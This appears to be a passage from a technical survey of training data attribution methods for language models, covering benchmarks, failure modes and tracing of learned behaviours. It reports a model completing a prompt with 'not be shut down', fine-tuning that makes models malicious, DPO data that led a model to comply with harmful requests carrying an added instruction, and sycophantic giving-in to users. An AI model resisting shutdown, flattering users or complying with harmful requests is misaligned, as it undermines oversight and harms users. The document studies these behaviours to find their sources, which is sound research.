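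The team tested TRAK on image models and on mT5, a language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia abstracts. They selected facts that mT5 got right only after the fine-tuning and tried to find the abstracts responsible. Such tests are much easier with few candidates. When Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on their 8-billion-parameter model, with about 300 distracting sentences per fact, TRAK scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001. Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's poor performance mainly to how it measures the model's output and to its failure to scale gradients to the same length, not to its use of several models.

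### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid most of these approximations by asking about one particular training run. If the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, the finished model depends only on how much weight each example gets. The effect of changing a weight slightly then has an exact value, which MAGIC computes:

1. Compute how the behaviour measure changes with the final parameters.
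2. Go back one training step, and compute how the weight of each example in that batch affected the behaviour through that step.
3. Work out how the behaviour depends on the parameters, and on the optimizer's running averages, before that step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start of training, and add up the contributions of each example.

Saving the model's state at every step would take too much storage, so the software saves some states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others.

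To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data many times, retrained the model each time, and compared the losses with MAGIC's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned Gemma on instructions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects correctly, not just their order. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing on Gemma, partly because they estimate how models behave on average over many training runs, whereas the test measured one specific run.

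MAGIC's accuracy fell when the team removed as much as 20% of the data, because even an exact derivative describes only small changes.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one query on a small model, MAGIC is still faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, which have to process the whole training set first. For a large pretrained model, a query would be very expensive. AI2 estimated that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost $2.75 million, so a single query on it would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million.

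MAGIC also requires a training run that the developer can repeat exactly and in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Many standard training recipes don't meet the second condition, and finding a version that does can take a lot of work. One solution is to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but then MAGIC can't measure the influence of the data from those steps.

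### Simulating subsets instead of retraining

Dagli and colleagues' own method, STRIDE, is designed to get the benefits of training on many subsets without doing the training. It divides the data into overlapping random subsets. For each subset, it learns a small matrix, called a steering operator, that uses the model's internal state to adjust the next-token probabilities, while the model's parameters stay fixed. STRIDE fits each operator to improve predictions on its own subset and hardly change them on other text.

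To trace an output, the software applies each operator in turn and records the change in loss. It then uses LASSO, which ContextCite also uses, to find a small set of training examples whose combined effects explain these changes. In the largest experiment, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million examples. In theory, that many subsets is enough if only about 50 examples matter for each query.

That assumption looks doubtful for ordinary answers. Dagli and colleagues report that influence was concentrated in a small fraction of their data, but in Grosse and colleagues' study, the top 1% of sequences (114,000 of 11.4 million) accounted for about half or less of the positive influence.

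On four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE had an LDS between 0.16 and 0.18. This was higher than any other method tested, but it means the scores only weakly predicted the effects of changing the data. Scoring the largest model took just 9.9 hours on one graphics processor. On a fine-tuned Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the LDS ranged from 0.16 to 0.40, depending on the dataset.

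One of the team's examples shows why a plausible-looking ranking needs checking. They gave a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and it continued "not be shut down." STRIDE traced this to advice for federal contractors on US government shutdowns. The passage may have had some influence through the word "shutdown", but nobody tested this by retraining the model without the passage.

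### Training the model on its own output

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual question. They train the finished model on the output they want to explain, and look for the training examples whose loss changes most. This works because the influence formula is symmetric. To a first approximation, z affects q as much as q affects z:

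∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(z) = ∇L(z) · H⁻¹∇L(q)

DABGO makes two copies of the model. It trains one copy for ten steps to make the output more probable, and the other for ten steps in the opposite direction to make it less probable. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. Scoring doesn't require a gradient for each training example, but every query requires two passes over the whole training corpus. Because the score is an absolute value, it also can't distinguish examples that made the output more likely from those that made it less likely.

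The team trained two GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books. For four outputs of the book model, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages their method ranked highest and retrained. The loss on those outputs rose more than when they removed passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or an embedding search. Retraining is the right kind of test, but four outputs from a tiny model are not much evidence. In one of the Wikipedia examples, the top passage contained the same phrase as the output, "centered on the city of Rome", so an exact text search would also have found it.

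### Choosing a method

If the training data are available, text search is usually the best first step because it is fast and may reveal an obvious source. Which method to use next depends mainly on the size of the model, the number of queries, and whether the developer can repeat the training.

| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Main cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Nothing from the model except its response | A very large index, then seconds per response | To find where exact wording appears |
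| BM25 or embedding similarity | A query, but not the model | A search index | To find passages that state a fact or discuss a topic |
| TrackStar | The finished model and the optimizer's record of gradient sizes | One gradient per passage and a very large index | To rank pretraining passages for many queries |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates | A gradient per example at every checkpoint | To find examples that mattered early in training |
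| SOURCE | Checkpoints from each segment of training | Gradients and curvature for each segment | When the timing of an example matters |
| Datamodels | The ability to train very many models | The training runs | To study small models very accurately |
| TRAK | Several trained models | A gradient per example for each model | For many queries on a small or medium-sized model |
| MAGIC | A smooth training run that can be repeated exactly | Three to five times the cost of training, per query | For a few important questions about a fine-tuning run |
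| STRIDE | The finished model | Fitting the steering operators once | For a quick first ranking that other tests will check |
| DABGO | The finished model | Two passes over the data per query | For a few queries on a small corpus |

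## Where training data attribution goes wrong and how to notice

An attribution method always produces a ranking, even a meaningless one. Some failures have visible signs, such as the same document ranking first for unrelated queries. Investigators can detect others only by planting a document with a known effect or retraining the model.

### Scores that do not match the known cause

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that accuracy varied a lot between test examples. Bae and colleagues later found that most such mismatches occur because the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. This defends the formula, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what retraining would do.

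In 2024, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* extended the warning to chat models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then traced the models' harmful answers. Three gradient methods ranked a harmful example first for 92.5% to 95% of Llama's answers when the mix included 20 harmless examples, but for only 0.1% to 7.3% when it included 230. RepSim, a much simpler method, compares the model's internal state at the last token of the query with its state at the last token of each training example. It was right 97.7% of the time.

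One possible reply is that the test used the wrong counterfactual. It assumes that the harmful examples were the influential ones, but nobody removed them one at a time to check. They mattered as a group, since Llama complied with over 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture and with 0.48% after training on harmless data alone. But 20 similar examples can substitute for one another, so each may have had little effect by itself. Another possible reply is that the approximations tested were too crude, since EK-FAC was not among them. Li and colleagues also blame approximation errors, as well as uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their more basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

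Neither reply explains why the worst result was so far below chance. Picking one of the 250 examples at random would find a harmful one 8% of the time, so a score of 0.1% suggests a systematic error. The most likely cause is a few harmless examples with very large gradients that rank first for almost every query. An investigator can check for this by counting how often each example ranks first for unrelated queries.

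### Known sources that rank near the bottom

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, a test with known correct answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it.

In one task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same made-up value for every input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each of 50 functions, ranging from tutorials to test files. The queries, such as "The output of f2(67) is", use a phrase and a range of numbers that never appear in those documents. In the other task, the model learns rules that sort objects into two queues by a single property. The queries describe new objects with new combinations of properties.

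The team also trained versions of the function task with distractors. Each distractor is a single line that copies the wording of a query and ends in the right value, but describes a different function. The measure is recall: if N documents teach a fact, it is the share of them that rank in the top N. A random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them. These are the averages over three training runs for the function task, except that BM25 needs only one run because it does not use the model:

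| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | EK-FAC with distractors | BM25 with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

With distractors, TRAK scored almost zero throughout. On the queue rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32. BM25, the keyword search, scored perfectly on both tasks without distractors, because the queries and the right documents share rare words. In the function task, the shared word is the function's name, which the distractors lack.

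Some of TRAK's decline comes from compressing the gradients too much. The standard version compresses each document's gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

The decline may also be partly due to the model seeing each document fewer times. Every run without distractors had about 1,000 training steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. Fine-tuning also damaged the models. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 31.5% for a model trained on the functions, so the study's exact figures may not apply to a model in ordinary use.

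Planted facts can also expose software errors. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 can process the padding in front of a short text as if it were content. The padding can then dominate the gradient and leave an attribution method ranking training examples no better than chance. An investigator without a known answer to check against could easily mistake that ranking for a real result.

### Why the evidence disappears

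The benchmark's low scores come partly from the usual training loss, −log p, which is also called cross-entropy. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. If g is the gradient of p, then

gradient of −log p = −g/p

gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)] = −g/[p(1 − p)]

For a token with probability p, the cross-entropy gradient is (1 − p) times the log-odds gradient. A token with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1% of its log-odds weight, and a token with a probability of 0.5 keeps half. Successful fine-tuning makes the tokens that state a new fact highly probable, so the most relevant tokens can contribute almost nothing to the score.

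Averaging over the whole document then hides the remaining signal. In an invented example, five of a document's 240 tokens state the fact, each with a probability of 0.99 and a log-odds score of 1. The other 235 have a probability of 0.5 and random log-odds scores of about ±0.1. Under cross-entropy, the five tokens contribute a total of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, while the random scores typically add up to about ±0.8, so the document's rank depends mostly on chance. Under log-odds, the five tokens contribute 5 and the random scores about ±1.5. Averaging only the ten highest log-odds scores separates the documents further, giving about 0.6 for this one and 0.2 for one that does not state the fact.

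Yu and colleagues tried both repairs. One method they tested multiplies the query's gradient by each document's. On data with 50 documents per fact and distractors, its recall was 0.01 with the usual score, 0.30 with only the ten highest tokens, 0.35 with log-odds, and 1.00 with both repairs. Averaged over all settings, the two repairs together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Even with both repairs, recall averaged only 0.55 for EK-FAC on the queue rules and 0.13 for TrackStar on functions with distractors.

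Document length also caused failures. The distractors had about 12 tokens and the real documents about 240, so dividing scores by length favoured the distractors. For the simple gradient product with log-odds, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85. If the top-ranked documents are unusually short, an investigator should suspect this problem.

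The factor (1 − p) belongs in the influence formula because more training on a token the model already predicts changes the parameters very little, even if that token mattered much more earlier in training. The log-odds score removes this factor, so it no longer estimates the effect of slightly reweighting a document at the end of training. It could still be better at predicting what happens when a developer retrains without the document, but only retraining can show whether it is.

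### Documents that state a fact but hardly matter

Yu and colleagues ran that test on an older benchmark, FTRACE-TREX. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned from them. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest, less than 1% of the data, and retrained the model from its pretrained state. The table shows how far accuracy on the 50 facts fell, in percentage points, compared with models retrained on all the data. The gradient methods' results are averages over eight seeds.

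| Examples removed | Usual score | Log-odds score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 8 | 40 |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 30 | 44 |
| Top-ranked by the gradient product | 7 | 22 |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 15 | – |
| All those labelled as stating the facts | 9 | – |

Changing the loss also helped here, especially for TRAK, whose effect became almost five times as large. Keeping only the ten highest tokens made much less difference than it did on the invented facts, and with log-odds it changed the result by at most six points in either direction.

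Removing every example labelled as stating one of the facts lowered the score by only 9 points. BM25's selection included 76% of those examples and the log-odds version of TRAK's only 24%, yet removing TRAK's selection lowered it far more. A benchmark that only checks whether a method finds the labelled documents would rank BM25 higher. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tail-patch scores, and here it held after full retraining.

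Removing the log-odds selections, which did the most damage to accuracy on the 50 facts, also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation by 8 to 15 points. Accuracy on facts with different relations hardly changed. If the relation is place of birth, for example, the model may have learned from some of the removed examples how to answer any question about birthplaces. Measuring accuracy on related facts alongside the target facts shows how much of the effect is general.

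### Simple methods that do as well

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three.

The first task was to select data to fine-tune Llama 3 8B for each of three tests. Random selections averaged 60.2 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 59.6 on the mathematics test GSM8K and 65.6 on the reasoning test BBH. LESS, a gradient method designed for this purpose, scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 with about 11 times as much computation. The three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU, so LESS may not be worse than random selection, but these results don't justify the extra computation. A method based on the model's internal states matched the random average on GSM8K and beat it on the other two tests.

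For the second task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They scored each method by its average precision, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others. With Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim scored 0.989. When the harmless data also included refusals of unsafe requests, RepSim's score fell to 0.585, and the score for LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The score for WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817.

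The attribution methods evidently confused refusals with unsafe answers because they look alike. A refusal may still strongly influence how the model handles unsafe requests, but deleting it would probably make the model less safe. A developer who only wants to remove unsafe text would do better with a classifier. For other behaviours, a developer can add a few examples that resemble the ones teaching the behaviour but teach the opposite, and check whether the method can tell the two kinds apart.

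The third task shows how much a benchmark's design affects the result. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training documents with related ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching names would no longer help keyword search. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 put 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while RepSim and a gradient similarity method each put 63% there. On the invented functions of Yu and colleagues, where names were unique and queries had an unfamiliar form, BM25 scored perfectly and RepSim averaged 0.10. Neither result shows which method will work on a developer's own data.

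### Methods that disagree

If two methods attribute an output to different documents, they may be measuring different things. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

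Methods that used the same kind of information agreed most, although often only moderately. The rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost unrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. Across kinds, only pairings of word-based and embedding methods exceeded 65%.

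One result looks contradictory. The rankings from plain gradients and from gradients adjusted for curvature had almost no average correlation, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. The arithmetic suggests a different explanation. Their test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so a ranking in exactly the reverse order counts as a perfect prediction. The accuracy for a query is therefore about

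(1 + |τ|)/2

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two methods. An average accuracy of 75% means that |τ| averages about 0.5. The average of τ itself can then be near zero only if the methods broadly agree on some queries and give broadly opposite rankings on others. That would matter a great deal to an investigator, because a reversed ranking confuses the examples that encouraged a behaviour with those that discouraged it. The tail-patch score is a quick way to check the direction.

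Attribution methods can agree and still be wrong. For example, two gradient methods that both use cross-entropy will underrate the same tokens, those the model predicts confidently. When different kinds of method disagree about an important result, the developer can retrain the model separately without each method's top documents and see which removal has the larger effect.

### Results that change from run to run

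Retraining can mislead too. In the FTRACE-TREX experiment, Yu and colleagues chose facts that the original model answered correctly. When they retrained it on all the data with new seeds, the new models answered only 86% of those facts correctly on average, with a range from 80% to 92%. Comparing models retrained without some of the data to the original would therefore have added about 14 points to the apparent effect of every removal.

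Differences between runs can be much larger. In the invented-function task with distractors and ten documents per fact, three runs that differed only in the order of the data averaged 77.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points.

Removing a training document therefore changes the model's behaviour by an amount, Δ_s, that depends on the seed s shared by the runs with and without the document. For this reason, Nguyen, Seo and Oh treat attribution scores as random quantities in *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning* (2023). They found that training noise often outweighs the effect of a single example.

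The right measurement depends on the investigator's purpose. To explain why a released model behaves as it does, the investigator needs Δ_s for the seed that produced it, which requires repeating that run exactly. To decide what to leave out of the next model, the investigator needs the average of Δ_s over many seeds, because nobody knows which one the next run will resemble. The spread across seeds also matters, because an average fall of 30% in some behaviour could mean that it weakens by about 30% in every run, or that it vanishes in three runs out of ten and stays the same in the rest.

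The noise also limits which claims a developer can test. Suppose the log-probability of an answer varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, and removing one document lowers its average by 0.02. With R runs on the full data and R without the document, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/R). For the effect to be twice the standard error, R must be 800, which means 1,600 runs. If removing 100 documents lowers the average by 1, a single pair of runs would usually reveal the drop. Retraining tests of language models are therefore practical for groups of documents but seldom for single ones.

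### A short checklist

- Compare the method with a random ranking, BM25 and RepSim, and with a content classifier if the aim is to filter data. For 5,000 documents, BM25 took Yu and colleagues about six seconds, while computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took 39 hours on one high-end graphics processor.
- Retrain with several seeds, the same ones for the full and the reduced data, and leave the original model out of the comparison.
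- Remove random documents as well, matched to the top-ranked ones in number, length, source and format. Matching the format helps to separate the effect of a fact from that of a general answer pattern. Fix the number in advance, because taking the top 500 documents for each of the 50 facts would have removed between 4,800 and 18,200 documents in total, depending on the method.
- Choose settings such as the damping and the number of tokens to keep on one set of queries, and report results on another. Word some of the held-out queries differently from the training documents, so that a method can't succeed just by matching their form.

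## Tracing behaviours learned after pretraining

The methods described so far mostly start from one query, such as a single answer or fact. But developers often worry about a habit, such as giving in to users who object, that appears in thousands of answers on unrelated subjects. Tracing one of those answers may only turn up training examples on the same subject. To trace the habit, the investigator needs to measure it across all of the answers.

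Post-training datasets are easier to work with than pretraining data because they are smaller. A preference dataset may contain a few hundred thousand pairs, so a developer can score every pair, change the dataset and repeat that stage of training to check the result.

### A vector for a change in behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, represent a behaviour as a direction in the model's internal state. Their method compares a model before and after preference training with DPO:

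1. Take a prompt that the two versions answer differently.
2. Run the earlier version on the prompt followed by each answer, and average its internal state at one layer over the answer's tokens.
3. Subtract the average for the old answer from the average for the new one. The result, b, is the behaviour vector.
4. For each preference pair in the training data, subtract the average for the rejected answer from the average for the chosen one, again using the earlier version. Call the result d.
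5. Score the pair by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

In an invented two-dimensional example, b is (3, 1). A pair with d = (2, 1) scores 0.99, so training on it should push the model in the direction it changed. A pair with d = (−2, 0.5) scores −0.84 and should push the model the other way.

RepSim, the simple method that did well at finding unsafe examples, compares internal states too. Subtracting one answer's internal states from the other's should also remove much of what the two answers share, such as their subject. But the score uses no gradients and does not estimate the effect of removing a pair, so the ranking needs to be tested by retraining.

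### Finding a fault that nobody was looking for

Investigators can also use these vectors to find behaviours they did not suspect. Xiao and Aranguri took random samples of real user prompts and of preference pairs for OLMo 2 7B, and put the cosines in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. They then used a clustering program to move similar rows and similar columns next to each other. A block of high cosines links a group of prompts whose answers changed in the same way to a group of pairs that may explain the change.

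In some blocks, the model had learned harmless behaviours, putting section titles in bold and replying to greetings at greater length. Another block contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. In the matching training pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

After DPO, the model still refused harmful requests sent on their own, but sometimes complied when the user added an unrelated, harmless instruction. On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63% of its answers were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO. A safety test that used only requests without the added instruction would have missed the problem.

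The bad pairs arose by accident from the way AI2 built the dataset. AI2 collected answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and paired the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the others. Whenever the top answer complied and the other refused, the pair trained the model to comply.

To trace the fault, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts that triggered it and ranked all 378,341 preference pairs. They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched the chosen and rejected answers, and repeated the DPO training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers afterwards:

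| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 | – |
| LESS (gradients) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 | $320 |
| Behaviour vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 | $30 |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 | $500 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the behaviour vector reduced harmful answers by 63%, and switching them instead gave a 78% reduction. But switching 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful answers by 35%, so almost half of the 78% reduction may have little to do with which pairs the method chose. Random switching probably weakens DPO in general and leaves the model closer to its earlier, safer version. Consistent with this, scores on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to about 68% with either kind of switching.

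When the researchers removed pairs, the behaviour vector beat the other methods only at 30,000 pairs. When they switched 12,000 pairs, it did worse than random switching (6.33% against 5.16%), and LESS did better than both, at 2.57%. The study's error ranges cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. Random removal gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%, so gaps of about a percentage point could be noise.

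The $30 covers only the ranking. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri had a language model write 8,000 candidates. They then sampled 100 answers to each candidate from each of the two versions of OLMo, both with and without the added instruction, for a total of 3.2 million answers. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity ratings could be made without them.

Removing whole sources worked even better. The researchers found the models that had written an unusually large share of the chosen answers in the top 3,000 pairs, and removed all data from the worst four. When they ranked each pair by its best match among the 150 vectors, this reduced harmful answers to 1.17% without lowering the mathematics score. Removing all data from four other models that contributed a similar amount would show how much of the improvement came from which models were chosen.

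### Influence on a concept

*Concept Influence* uses a direction in the internal state as the target of an influence function. If v is a direction that corresponds to a trait such as malice, and a(x) is the model's internal state on a test prompt x, the behaviour measure is

f = v · a(x)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. The calculation takes 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence function. Neither figure includes preparing the curvature matrix.

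Two approximations are much faster. Leaving out the curvature, and the way the parameters connect the test prompt to the training example, leaves only v and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the internal state. Training moves the model from the answer y′ that it would have written towards the training answer y, so the difference between their internal states can stand in for that gradient:

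projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the training prompt. Computing the projection difference took 142 seconds, most of it spent generating the model's own answers. The Vector Filter, v · a(x, y), leaves those answers out. It took 57 seconds and was about 20 times as fast as an influence function. The projection difference closely resembles Xiao and Aranguri's score, but uses the model's own answer in place of the rejected one.

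The researchers tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B with four fine-tuning datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained malicious opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes, any of which can make a model broadly malicious. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had a language model judge how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on the whole mixture.

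The two fast methods worked well when the bad data resembled the tested behaviour, as the malicious opinions did. On the mathematical mistakes, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A wrong calculation doesn't look malicious, so it presumably has little effect on the malice direction, even if training on it makes the model worse. The fast methods are therefore least reliable for side effects that a person reading the data would also miss.

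### A simple formula for refusal

A single direction can't show which kinds of request a training example teaches the model to refuse. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal state as a large number of features, few of which are active at once. They first fit a formula that predicts refusal from these features:

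W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X contains the activity of each feature on each test prompt, Y contains the log-probability that the model answers "I can't", and W has one weight per feature. The term λI keeps the weights from becoming too large.

The method scores a training example by taking one training step on it, measuring the changes in X and Y, and calculating the change in W. An example can therefore affect W by changing which features a prompt activates or how readily the model refuses when the same features are active.

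The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 200 training examples. One example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. Training on it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as intended. It also strengthened refusal's link to a feature that responds to descriptions of religious and ethnic groups, and weakened its link to one that responds to requests for copyright permission.

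The formula is a rough approximation. On three sets of prompts, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were right in 64% to 70% of cases. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 50% to 68%. An example can also change refusals in ways the 75 features do not capture.

Habibi and colleagues then used the scores to clean the data. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 74 of 100 harmful requests and 4 of 100 harmless ones. After fine-tuning on all 200 examples, it refused 97 harmful requests and 38 harmless ones. When people reviewed the flagged examples and removed those that seemed to affect the wrong features before fine-tuning, the model refused 96 harmful requests and 28 harmless ones. Compared with fine-tuning on all the examples, this raised accuracy, the share of requests correctly refused or answered, by 4.5 percentage points to 84%, still below the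 original model's 85%. Removing examples automatically raised accuracy by only half a point, or one request.

The study used one training run for each condition and did not include a comparison with removing examples at random. The balance between refusals and helpful answers also differed between the datasets. If the removed examples were mainly refusals, the smaller number of refusals in the data could explain part of the improvement.

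### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Some behaviours don't come from a small set of training examples that a ranking could find. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct multiple-choice answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Yet only 4% of the preference data were multi-turn conversations. In 11 examples the user corrected a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in.

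The increase came mainly from the choice of models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on this test. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the score that best explains the labels is

ln[p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y)]

where the two probabilities are those that the two models give to an answer y. Training towards this score pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one. That can include sycophancy, even though the answers in the data don't display it.

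To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. They also trained OLMo on the original Qwen answers twice, first with the larger model's answers labelled as chosen and then with the labels reversed. The student's sycophancy rate was 35% with the first labelling and 0.6% with the second. The texts were identical, so their content alone can't explain the difference.

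They then ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them, which had little effect. They used a version of the behaviour vector that Xiao and Aranguri had found less effective, so a better vector might have helped somewhat. But if all 260,000 pairs contributed equally, removing any 60,000 would undo only about 23% of the increase. It is more useful here to attribute the increase to the pair of source models, because a developer can replace one of them and regenerate the answers.

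### Which stage of training is responsible

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy is already present before preference training. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

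The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues also found that preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic on every benchmark, by 2 to 4 points. Blank and colleagues found that the official preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less sycophantic, but when they replaced Tülu's preference answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The effect of preference training on sycophancy evidently depends on which models write the answers.

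For OLMo 3, the studies differ mainly on the size of the increase, and differences between their tests may explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues challenged correct answers with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and OLMo 3 gave in 60.5% of the time even before preference training, compared with 12% in the other study. When a model already gives in most of the time, there is less room to detect a further increase.

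Expressing one score as a share of another can also hide an increase. In the opinion benchmark, the model picks one of two positions, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree with it about half the time if users' opinions were evenly split. OLMo 3 agreed with the user in 79.6% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 93.5% at the end of training. The first score is 85% of the second, but subtracting 50 points from each for chance agreement lowers that share to 68%.

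Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a sycophancy direction. In two of the three model families, the preference data and the supervised fine-tuning data had similar averages. But there was much more fine-tuning data, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers say this evidence is suggestive but does not prove a causal link. The Qwen pairs are a reason for caution because they taught sycophancy without looking sycophantic.

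Human preferences may also add some pressure on models to validate users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, though, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Tracing reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the examples to trace are the answers the model writes during training, called rollouts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, which tests whether attribution methods can find the rollouts that taught a planted behaviour, in this case answering one nonsense word with another. Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten examples to introduce the behaviour, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps,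 a randomly chosen half of the rollouts earned a large bonus if they contained the second word.

The cause was therefore known in advance. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, training without the rewarded rollouts made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

Nautiyal first scored whole training steps and measured the share of top-ranked rollouts that had really earned the bonus:

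| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that targets the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by gradient size (second row) uses no information about the behaviour, yet in two of the three runs it did slightly better than the targeted methods, which look successful on their own.

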